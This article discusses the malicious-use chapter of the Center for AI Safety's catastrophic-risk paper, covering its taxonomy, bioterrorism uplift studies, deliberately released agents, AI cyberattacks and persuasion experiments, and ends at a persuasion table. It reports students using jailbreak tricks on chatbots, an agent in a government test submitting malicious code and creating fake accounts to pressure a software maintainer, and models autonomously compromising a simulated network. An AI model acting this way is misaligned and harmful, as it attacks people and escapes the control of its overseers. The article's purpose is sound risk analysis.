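# Malicious use in the Center for AI Safety's "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks"

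## What are the paper's four categories, and how were they received?

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* surveys the ways advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm on a very large scale. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside published it in June 2023 at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation that Hendrycks directs. They sort the dangers into four categories: malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Malicious use, the first category, means harm that people cause with AI on purpose. The chapter on it covers both terrorists who engineer a virus and governments that use AI to make their rule permanent. Much of the later argument over the word "misuse" concerns whether two such different dangers belong under one heading.

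"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" defines a catastrophic risk as one that threatens devastating consequences for vast numbers of people. It defines an existential risk more narrowly, as the threat of a disaster from which humanity could never recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia.

### Origin and audience

In late May 2023, the Center for AI Safety released its Statement on AI Risk, a single 22-word sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The statement gave no reasons and met with some scepticism, for instance in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The paper appeared about three weeks later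 and supplies those reasons. The Center for AI Safety announced it in a newsletter for non-technical readers as an answer to the question of why AI is such a risk in the first place.

The authors therefore wrote for a general audience. Each chapter describes specific hazards and includes an invented story, a "positive vision" of how things might go well and a list of proposed measures. An appendix answers twelve common questions, such as why people could not simply switch off an AI that became dangerous. The authors kept revising the text until October 2023, and the October version cites a September 2023 video by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. They assign no probabilities to the four categories, so readers cannot tell from the paper which one they consider most pressing.

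### Four causes

What separates the categories is the proximate cause of the harm, the thing that most directly brings it about.

| Category | What happens | Cause | Nearest cause in Yampolskiy (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People deliberately use AI to do harm | Intentional | On purpose |
| AI race | Competition pushes states and companies to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them | Environmental or structural | Environment |
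| Organizational risks | Human error and complex systems produce accidents | Accidental | By mistake |
| Rogue AIs | People fail to control agents far more intelligent than themselves | Internal | Independently |

The list of causes resembles one in the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI, which the paper cites. As Slattery, Saeri and colleagues explain in *The AI Risk Repository* (2026), Yampolskiy classified dangerous AI by whether it becomes dangerous before or after deployment, and by whether the cause is someone's intent, a mistake, the environment or the system itself. Hendrycks and his co-authors keep the causes but drop the timing. They also use "environment" to mean competition among companies and states, whereas Yampolskiy used it for outside factors beyond the system's control.

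Because the four categories are defined by cause, the same disaster can fall into any of them, depending on how it came about. An engineered pandemic counts as malicious use if a terrorist group asked an AI for the design, and as a rogue AI risk if an AI agent outside human control made the pathogen to protect itself, a possibility the authors raise in their last chapter.

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" describes four hazards under malicious use. AI could enable people without expertise to design and make biological weapons. Someone could order an AI agent, a system that acts on its own to pursue a goal, to cause destruction, or release one because they believe AI should replace humanity. Persuasive AI could flood a society with personalised disinformation and exploit people's trust in chatbots. Governments or companies could use surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons to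 concentrate power until nobody can displace them, which is known as lock-in. The paper proposes biosecurity measures, restricted access to dangerous systems, research on detecting abnormal behaviour, and legal liability for developers.

### One actor is enough

Much of the chapter rests on the observation that when many people have access to a powerful technology, one of them can be enough to cause a disaster, however responsibly the rest behave. Even a well-meaning actor can cause one. For example, a research group may publish a model because it expects medical benefits, and so make it available to people who want to build weapons. Philosophers use the term "unilateralist's curse" for situations like this, where each of several parties can act alone and the most optimistic one therefore decides for everyone.

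The chance that at least one group wrongly releases a dangerous system grows quickly with the number of groups that hold it. If 20 groups each have an independent 5% chance of doing so, all 20 hold back with probability 0.95^20, about 36%, so the chance of at least one release is about 64%. For *n* groups, each with chance *p*, the formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 5% each, the chance is about 23% for five groups and more than 99% for a hundred. To keep the total for 20 groups at 10%, each group would have to cut its own chance to about 0.5%.

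The weak point is the assumption that the groups decide independently. Developers run similar safety tests, read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so their mistakes tend to coincide. If all 20 groups always decided alike, the chance of at least one wrongful release would be 5%, the same as for one group. A case in between is more realistic. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the standard safety test has a flaw, and each group has a 10% chance of wrongful release if it does and none if it does not. Each group's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance of at least one wrongful release is about 44%.

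Differences between groups, by contrast, raise the chance of a release. If 19 groups would never release the system and the twentieth certainly would, the average is still 5%, but release is certain. This is closer to the paper's concern, and it explains why raising average standards across an industry may achieve little while one careless member doesn't meet them. Competition can also make every group more willing to take risks at the same time.

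Releasing a system is only the first step towards harm. Somebody must then want to misuse it and succeed, and defenders must fail to stop them. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that wider access to dangerous capabilities is a huge problem only if they are "offense-dominant", meaning that AI does not strengthen defenders as much as attackers. The one-actor argument is therefore strongest for pandemics, where one success can spread across the world, and considerably weaker for disinformation, where a single liar has to compete with everyone else for attention.

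### Misuse from below and from above

The authors see a danger in keeping dangerous AI away from nearly everyone, the obvious remedy if one actor is enough to cause a catastrophe. Frightened governments might turn to intense surveillance and leave AI to a trusted minority, which could then entrench itself. The authors call misuse by citizens "bottom-up" and misuse by those who already hold power, such as governments and companies, "top-down".

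The chapter is organized around this distinction because a measure against one form of malicious use can worsen the other. Restricting access to the technology makes it harder for a small group to build a weapon, but easier for those who hold the technology to dominate everyone else. Distributing it freely has the opposite effects. The Center for AI Safety describes the same dilemma for information, where unchecked AI propaganda erodes trust, but a central authority that uses AI to suppress falsehoods may be worse than the falsehoods.

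Hendrycks and his co-authors ask for a balance. In their positive vision, no individual or small group could cause a catastrophe with AI. The most dangerous systems would either not exist or belong to a democratically accountable body under strong checks and balances, and monitoring would go no further than needed to make the risks negligible. In this chapter they mostly leave open how a society would set up such a body and keep it accountable once it held such powerful technology, although they return to public control of AI in their chapter on the AI race.

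### Other ways to divide the field

Other writers have drawn the lines elsewhere, and two subjects in particular move around: cyberattacks and the concentration of power.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a joint report from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and other institutions, was the best-known earlier treatment of the subject. It assumes malicious intent and sorts threats by what they attack, under the headings of digital, physical and political security. Cyberattacks come under digital security. Hendrycks and his co-authors instead discuss cyberwarfare and autonomous weapons in their chapter on the AI race, reasoning that competition drives states to build them. That makes sense for armies, but it leaves their malicious use chapter without a section on criminal hackers, who fit their definition of malicious use exactly.

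Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell built their taxonomy around accountability. Their decision tree, which Arda summarises in *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), begins with whether anyone in particular is accountable for a system that harms a whole society. Two of its six types of risk, weaponisation by criminals and by states, are deliberate. These roughly match the distinction between bottom-up and top-down misuse, though a state may aim its weapons at another state rather than its own citizens.

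Google DeepMind's researchers sort risks into four areas: misuse, misalignment (an AI pursuing aims that its designers did not intend), mistakes, and structural risks. These match the 2023 paper's categories almost one for one. The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts writes for governments, has three categories. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists them as malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which include market concentration. Its summary also separates harms with established evidence, such as scams, from those with unclear but growing evidence, such as AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. An earlier edition of the international report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), had already warned that some of the malicious uses it covered might not be serious risks at present, so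 a risk's inclusion in a taxonomy is not evidence that it is serious.

Later schemes seldom classify concentration of power as misuse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists it under systemic risks, together with the lock-in of values. Slattery and colleagues put it under socioeconomic harm but keep large-scale surveillance and propaganda in their domain for malicious actors, which splits the chapter's account of an AI-supported dictatorship between two headings. There is a good case both for counting concentration of power as misuse and for placing it elsewhere. A ruler who uses AI to crush opposition acts intentionally, which is the 2023 paper's criterion for misuse. But a company can also become dominant without anyone misusing anything, because its product is better and its competitors fail. The chapter describes both situations as misuse.

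Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, surveys more than a dozen schemes for categorizing AI risks and finds the choice of categories "fairly subjective". He proposes describing each risk along seven dimensions, including intent, the entity that causes the harm and how far the effects reach. These descriptions still require judgement. For example, Chin classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as risks that mainly affect those directly involved, which is hard to accept for a contagious disease.

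### Uptake

The four categories spread quickly. The Decoder's *The four categories of catastrophic AI risks* described them to general readers in 2023 without criticism. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Dan Hendrycks on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks discussed malicious use, corporate and military races, and safer organisations. Scholars who write taxonomies usually list the paper among their predecessors. Arda does so before proposing four categories of his own, including malicious usage.

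The most ambitious of these later projects is a repository of 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, which Slattery and colleagues maintain at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. They cite the 2023 paper in their opening lines as an example of work on pandemics. The repository's classification of causes resembles the paper's scheme because both start from Yampolskiy's earlier work.

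Hendrycks reused the paper's chapter in his textbook on AI safety, where the section *Malicious Use* has review questions, including one on how the ideology of accelerationism might lead people to unleash rogue AIs on purpose. The online course provider DAIR.AI includes *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* in its reading library, which is better evidence of circulation than of influence. Hendrycks returned to malicious use in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which proposes a national strategy that includes keeping dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists.

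### Objections

Direct criticism of the paper is scarce. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) comes closest. This position paper restates the four categories, then objects to an exclusive focus on catastrophic risk because lost livelihoods and unequal access to AI can also destabilise societies. The objection may be fair to part of the AI safety community, but it doesn't apply to Hendrycks and his co-authors, who also reject an exclusive focus. In their section on how the risks connect, they argue that ignoring present harms makes those harms seem normal and lets a society drift into danger.

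The position paper draws on Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which divides the risks differently. She contrasts decisive risks, in which one abrupt event ends or cripples civilisation, with accumulative risks, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. The malicious use chapter includes both kinds. A released pathogen is a decisive risk, while a decade of personalised propaganda would be an accumulative one. Policies designed to catch a single dramatic attack could miss accumulative risks. The 2023 paper sorts risks by the intention behind the harm, which does not distinguish the two kinds.

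Two other critics object to the concept of misuse without naming this paper. Shlegeris argues that the word covers two threats that need different remedies. Against weak actors who gain destructive capabilities, a developer can train its models to refuse dangerous requests or can remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. Neither measure does much against the head of an AI company who wants to seize power, or a government that takes over the system, because these people control the safeguards. Against them he favors transparency, so that a small group can't conspire in secret, and security against insiders. He suspects that people justify their work on misuse by citing terrorists, then also take credit for reducing the larger danger of concentrated power. One reader replied, reasonably, that a chief executive whose model reliably refuses to help with a coup would need a version without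 safeguards, and a company can control who gets that version.

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" drew this distinction in 2023 and warned that measures against one threat could bring on the other. That answers Shlegeris's objection to the paper's analysis, but the objection holds for its proposals. Biosecurity, restricted access and the detection of abnormal behaviour mainly address bottom-up misuse. Liability constrains companies but would hardly deter a government, and the checks and balances that might do so appear in the paper's positive vision, not among its proposed measures.

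In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, based on research he did at OpenAI, Richard Ngo argues for dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. As AIs become agents, he argues, misusing one will mean telling it to do something by itself. After that instruction, events look much the same as if the AI had started on its own. The technical work overlaps too. Monitoring users requires much the same systems as monitoring AIs, and finding a backdoor that someone has planted in a model resembles finding a model that behaves well until it sees an opportunity to misbehave. Ngo prefers to talk about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to take power illegitimately, often without asking who in the group is in charge.

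The 2023 paper gives him some support. It classes the deliberate release of a destructive agent as malicious use, but its chapter on rogue AIs also mentions people who build power-seeking AIs with malicious intent. Its section on connections between risks blurs the boundaries further by describing a race that leads a company to cut back on security, after which someone steals or leaks its system and a malicious group uses it. Slattery and colleagues had the same difficulty when they coded risks by whether a human or an AI caused them. They found that 21% fitted neither answer, because the source was ambiguous or lay in the interaction between the two.

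Still, how an event begins matters for preventing it. Laws can deter a person from releasing an agent, and courts can punish one who has, but an AI that drifts from its instructions calls for better engineering. Ngo's own scheme also repeats a distinction from the chapter. His coalitions range from small ones, which concern people who fear that AI will spread too widely, to large ones, which concern people who fear that too few will control it. He observes that the threat of biological weapons is quite different when the suspect is a state, because a state will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes a model, so open publication might even help the defence. Both he and Shlegeris thus consider how much power the misuser already has, which is what the labels "bottom-up" and "top-down" describe.

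### Testing claims of malicious use

None of these schemes can establish whether a given misuse is likely. For that purpose, *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes three tests for an AI system X and a malicious use Y: plausibility (whether X can do Y at all), performance (how well X does Y), and observed use (whether people use X to do Y in practice).

Red teams usually test plausibility by acting as adversaries and trying to get the system to do something harmful. They can do this before release, but failing to elicit a capability does not prove that the system lacks it, since a better prompt or an added tool may bring it out later. Testing performance requires experiments that compare the system with other methods, including unaided humans, on quality, reliability and cost. A system that can do something once may still be of no use to a criminal who has a cheaper method.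 Evidence of observed use comes from AI providers' records, investigators and incident databases. It is the closest to the real world but also the most incomplete, because people who misuse AI try to hide it.

The same case can pass one test and fail another. In 2023, a developer built ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity. This was a real attempt at misuse, but the agent got no further than looking up nuclear weapons and posting some tweets.

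Goldstein and Sastry designed the framework for general-purpose systems and for bad actors whose skills, resources and intentions outsiders can only estimate. It is easiest to apply to bottom-up misuse, where a provider can test its own model and watch its own users. A government that builds a system for itself will not invite outside testers. The last test does little against lock-in, because by the time anyone could observe lock-in with certainty, it would be too late to act.

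## Can AI help individuals and small groups cause mass harm?

The malicious use chapter opens with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that hoped to bring about the end of the world. In March 1995 it released sarin, a chemical nerve agent that does not spread from person to person, on the Tokyo subway. Hendrycks and his co-authors count 13 dead and 5,800 seriously injured, though Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* puts the severe injuries at 50. The cult had also tried a biological weapon, botulinum toxin, and failed. According to *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), the cult did not understand the bacterium that produces the toxin. The fear is that AI could supply the knowledge such a group lacks.

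### The bioterrorism argument

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that engineers could make pathogens deadlier or more contagious than natural ones. A few decades ago, only a handful of leading scientists could synthesise a virus, but today an estimated 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens. The cost of custom-made DNA halves about every 15 months, and desktop synthesis machines may let buyers avoid the checks that suppliers run on orders. AI assistants could teach the remaining skills to far more people. The paper also argues that attackers have the advantage because a contagious disease can spread faster than people can defend against it. The Omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its detection.

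Some of these figures need qualifying. The price trend comes from a 2009 article, which cannot show how fast prices were falling in 2023. The 30,000 comes from Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but the chapter omits a condition he attaches to it. In Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, he says that at least 30,000 people can assemble an influenza virus from scratch, but that nobody yet knows of a virus that would cause a new pandemic if released. Esvelt (2021) had told the US Congress that, as far as anyone knew, no one had a credible pandemic-class weapon, though thousands of people might soon. *Delay, Detect, Defend*, his 2022 report and the chapter's source for the figure, warns that more than 1,000 people could assemble a pandemic virus once scientists had identified one.

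The 30,000 people can therefore copy a known virus, but according to Esvelt none of them could start a pandemic at will. AI could increase the risk by helping more people copy viruses or by helping someone find or design one that would spread, and the chapter does not distinguish between the two.

### Does risk grow with the number of capable people?

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" states that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the necessary skills and technology. Suppose each capable person has a one-in-a-million chance per year of carrying out a successful attack. For 30,000 people, the expected number of attacks is 30,000 × 0.000001 = 0.03 a year, or one every 33 years. If AI makes the number of capable people a hundred times larger, the expected number of attacks rises to 3 a year.

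The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, and we cannot confirm it from history. At 0.03 attacks a year, the chance of seeing none in 25 years is about 47%.

For the risk to grow in proportion to the pool, the newcomers must also resemble the people already in it. Each person's yearly chance of carrying out an attack is the chance that they try multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the 2.97 million newcomers are just as likely to try but only a hundredth as likely to succeed, they add about 0.03 attacks a year, and the risk only doubles even though the pool is a hundred times larger.

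Intent could raise or lower the figure. Transformer notes that American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Few people who spend years training as biologists want to commit mass murder. That is reassuring about the existing pool but less so about the newcomers, some of whom will have turned to AI because they want to attack. Ten thousand such people, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of success in a given year, would add one expected attack a year, about 33 times the original risk. So the size of the pool matters less than the number of people who already have a motive and lack only what AI can provide.

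### Toxic molecules and a classroom exercise

The chapter cites an experiment that Fabio Urbina and three colleagues reported in 2022 as evidence that AI can find new weapons. Urbina and Sean Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company whose software generates potential drug molecules and normally penalises predicted toxicity. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* describes how they changed the software to favour toxicity instead, for a conference on chemical and biological weapons. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

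All of this happened on a computer. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the team decided against testing any of the substances. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told the magazine that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of drug design, treats the experiment as proof that such software is easy to redirect, not that these particular molecules are toxic.

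The chapter is fair in calling the molecules "candidate" agents. Its suggestion that similar methods could produce deadlier and more contagious pathogens is less well supported. How well a virus spreads depends on its behaviour in a living host and in a population, and a model of chemical toxicity predicts neither. The experimenters had also worked with such software for decades, so their success is weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

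The chapter's claim about chatbots relies on *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), which describes an MIT class where three groups of three or four people without graduate training in the sciences spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four pathogens, pointed to published laboratory protocols and gave general advice on obtaining materials. Two groups used well-known tricks to get around occasional refusals, and the third met no refusals.

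Soice and colleagues call their study a "qualitative classroom exercise" and say that chatbots could not yet guide non-experts to reliably cause a pandemic. Hendrycks and his co-authors make the result sound more conclusive by writing that systems like ChatGPT can provide step-by-step instructions for creating deadly pathogens. The students did not have time to ask a chatbot to take them through a protocol.

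The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made a more basic objection in *Propaganda or Science*, an essay on the case against open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. 1a3orn followed the citations on biological weapons in one policy paper and found that much of the case led back to the MIT exercise. The essay sets two conditions for taking such a risk seriously. The AI must offer information that people cannot easily find elsewhere, and the lack of that information must be a real obstacle. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, for instance, is probably getting refined uranium, not learning the physics. The MIT exercise could not test the first condition because no group attempted the task with only a search engine.

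A follow-up study also lacked such a control group. One of its authors, replying to the essay, conceded that the study did not show that existing open-weight models significantly increase the risk, but maintained that more capable ones would. The author saw a chatbot as useful mainly as a cheap tutor that can explain an experiment and help when it goes wrong, and challenged anyone who was sure that this would not help bioterrorists to bet that it would not help pharmaceutical research either. 1a3orn answered that the overlap between the two kinds of work also undermines the remedy, since an attacker can put most laboratory questions to any chatbot in an innocent form. Both have a point, but neither argument establishes how large the effect is.

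### Experiments with a comparison group

Researchers call this effect uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with AI than with other available tools. Mouton and colleagues measured it at RAND, an American research organisation, using chatbots from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three played attackers in four invented scenarios. Eight had a chatbot and the internet, and four had only the internet. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan of attack, with at most 80 hours of work per member.

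Experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility (*B*) and operational feasibility (*O*). The overall score was the geometric mean, √(*B* × *O*), which is lower than the ordinary average when the two scores differ. For example, scores of 9 and 1 give 3 rather than 5. The study found no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a chatbot, and no team produced a workable plan.

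Twelve teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect. One extra team, with long experience of chatbots, scored highest. According to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, an online summary and discussion, the researchers credited this to the team's careful reading of scientific papers. The summary also reports that fewer experts scored this team's plan than the other teams' plans. Walsh (2024) concludes that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had access to AI. He also discusses an OpenAI study in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift in finding the relevant information. The uplift would have been statistically significant without a correction that critics disputed.

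By 2025 the models had become much better at biology. That spring SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that works on pandemic preparedness, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests knowledge of how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Scientists usually learn this in the lab. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the test, Transformer reports. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which require images, and reports that experts answered 21.1% of the rest correctly. The o3 result is evidence that chatbots can do more than repeat textbooks. But experts wrote the questions, and a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

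*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI helps beginners. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety classifiers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance in an equipped laboratory on tasks that modelled the steps of building a virus, using a harmless one. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

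The AI group did better on intermediate results. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, and even its upper end is far below a hundredfold increase. AI could still encourage more people to try, which the trial did not measure.

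This result offers limited reassurance. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Participants had just four hours of training in using chatbots, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. The models, now more than a year old, often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, a weakness that newer systems may not share. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. On the other hand, the trial gave participants a working laboratory and separate, partly simplified tasks, whereas a real attacker would have to set up the laboratory and combine all the steps.

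The trial also leaves out people who already have training. Transformer reports that in tests of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices. Most of the biosecurity experts it interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about beginners. If they are right, the main danger for now is that AI makes people who already have the skills more likely to succeed, and the chapter's emphasis on how many people have them is misplaced.

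### What companies have decided

AI companies have to decide on safeguards before anyone can answer these questions. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it applied stricter protections but admitted that it did not know how uplift in tests translates to the real world.

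Anthropic has since used two thresholds, which roughly follow the distinction between copying a known pathogen and creating a new one. The lower threshold covers help with existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and the higher one covers help with novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 the company judged that the more recent Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. These are decisions about precautions, and they do not establish that a novice could build a weapon with Opus 5.5.

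Many researchers remain worried. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in July 2026 on a survey in which 272 researchers gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and similar capabilities, even with efforts to prevent it. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so both a pandemic and a very expensive cyberattack could qualify.

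### Agents released on purpose

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" says that a person who wants to cause mass harm might release an AI agent to do the damage instead of using a pathogen. ChaosGPT, a 2023 agent instructed to destroy humanity, was harmless because, according to the paper, it could not make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread.

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" suggests several motives for releasing a more capable agent. Some people are malicious, and the paper cites research that puts sociopaths and psychopaths at around 3% of the population. Others may want revenge after automation destroys their livelihoods. Accelerationists want AI to develop as fast as possible and oppose restrictions on it. The paper also quotes prominent figures who accept or welcome AI succeeding humanity, including Google co-founder Larry Page and the computer scientists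 Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton. People who become attached to chatbots may also demand rights or freedom for them.

Most of this evidence is about personalities and opinions, and doesn't show that anyone intends to release a destructive program. Three percent of the world's population is about 240 million people, and almost none of them attempts mass murder. Sutton says that "we should not resist succession" to AI, but someone can believe this about the long-term future without wanting to release a destructive program now. A person who frees a chatbot out of sympathy means no harm, so the case hardly fits the paper's definition of malicious use.

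Still, one person is enough to start an agent, and that person may not need an ideology. Curiosity or a wish for attention would be enough. Starting an agent is also much easier than working with a virus, since it takes no laboratory and little training. But whether the agent could accomplish anything matters more.

In 2025 the answer was still mostly no. That April the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tasks an agent would need to master to copy itself and keep running. The best models could rent computing power and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up lasting copies of themselves.

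A year later, agents could do considerably more. During a test by the same institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. In a replay of the scenario, the model attacked just as often when researchers told it the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The testers had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. Those conditions are unusual for an ordinary customer but to be expected in a deliberate release.

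Neither test shows that an agent could survive for long while cloud providers and the police tried to shut it down. It would have to keep buying or stealing computing power.

### Cyberattacks

The evidence has changed most for hacking, another ability that ChaosGPT lacked, and is now stronger for it than for any other kind of attack. The malicious use chapter contains little about it because the paper covers cyberwarfare in its chapter on the AI race.

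On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. In every run that they completed, the two OpenAI models broke into and took over a simulated company network without human help. The institute had hardened the network and planted no weaknesses in it, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had defeated even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

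The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The institute still thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. At that price, lack of money would no longer stop a small criminal group, which would mainly need access to such a model without the safeguards.

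Criminals were already using weaker models effectively. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and extort them. The agent helped to break into networks, choose which data to take and write the threats. Some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Evidence of actual use like this is the hardest kind to obtain for biological weapons. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, whereas researchers can study a huge number of successful and failed cyberattacks.

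Theft and extortion on this scale fall far short of the paper's definition of a catastrophe. Attacks on hospitals, power grids or water supplies could kill many people, particularly if they happened together. Defenders have a better chance than they would against a new pathogen, because they can use the same models to look for weaknesses first. A company can also often fix its software in days, while a vaccine takes months. But many organisations are slow to install fixes, and an attacker with a capable agent can search for the ones that haven't installed them.

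## Can AI help a few people persuade and control a whole society?

Unlike attacks with pathogens or hacking tools, the harms in the rest of the malicious use chapter depend on what people believe and whom they obey. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that AI could help people manipulate what a society believes, and that a small group could use it to rule without the cooperation that rulers have always needed.

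### The persuasion argument

Disinformation, or falsehoods that people spread on purpose, is much older than AI. The chapter gives the example of American newspapers in the late 19th century that called for war with Spain because they expected sensational stories to sell. Until recently, the automated accounts that spread disinformation on social media relied on human operators or crude text generators. A language model can write a different message for every reader, run continuously and talk to millions of people at once.

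"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" also raises the concern that people's trust in AI could be exploited. By 2023, hundreds of thousands of people were paying for chatbots marketed as friends or lovers. Such a chatbot learns a great deal about its user, and an assistant with access to someone's email and files learns even more. Whoever controls the system could use that knowledge and the user's trust to spread disinformation.

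Only a few organisations can build the most advanced systems, and they could use them to promote their own version of events. A government could do the same with an AI fact-checker that corrects most common misconceptions but gives false answers on subjects such as the government's human rights abuses. Even an accurate fact-checker would leave the public dependent on a system that could fail or be hacked.

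"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" predicts harm whether many people have AI persuasion tools or only a few do. If everyone has them, falsehoods multiply until people no longer know whom to trust, and they retreat into like-minded groups or rely on a handful of established sources. If only a few have them, those few choose what everyone else hears. Because the theory predicts harm in both cases, it is hard to refute as a whole, but researchers can test its parts, starting with whether AI changes people's minds at all.

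### Experiments on persuasion

AI does persuade people, at least when they agree to talk to it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) reports on chatbots that argued for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers who competed for cash prizes.

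| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Immediate shift, in points out of 100 | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy issues | 76,977 | No persuasive conversation | 8.3 with a basic instruction to persuade, 10.6 with an instruction to use facts | 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, elections | About 2,300 in the US, 1,530 in Canada, 2,118 in Poland | A chatbot arguing for the rival candidate | Among opposing voters, 1.5 to 3.9 in the US and about 10 in Canada and Poland | About a third of the US effect after a month |
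| Hackenburg and colleagues, contest with experts | 2,782 who answered a follow-up survey | A neutral chat, and human persuaders | 12.9 for AI, 7.3 for humans | 1.9 for AI, 0.4 for humans after 5 to 10 months |

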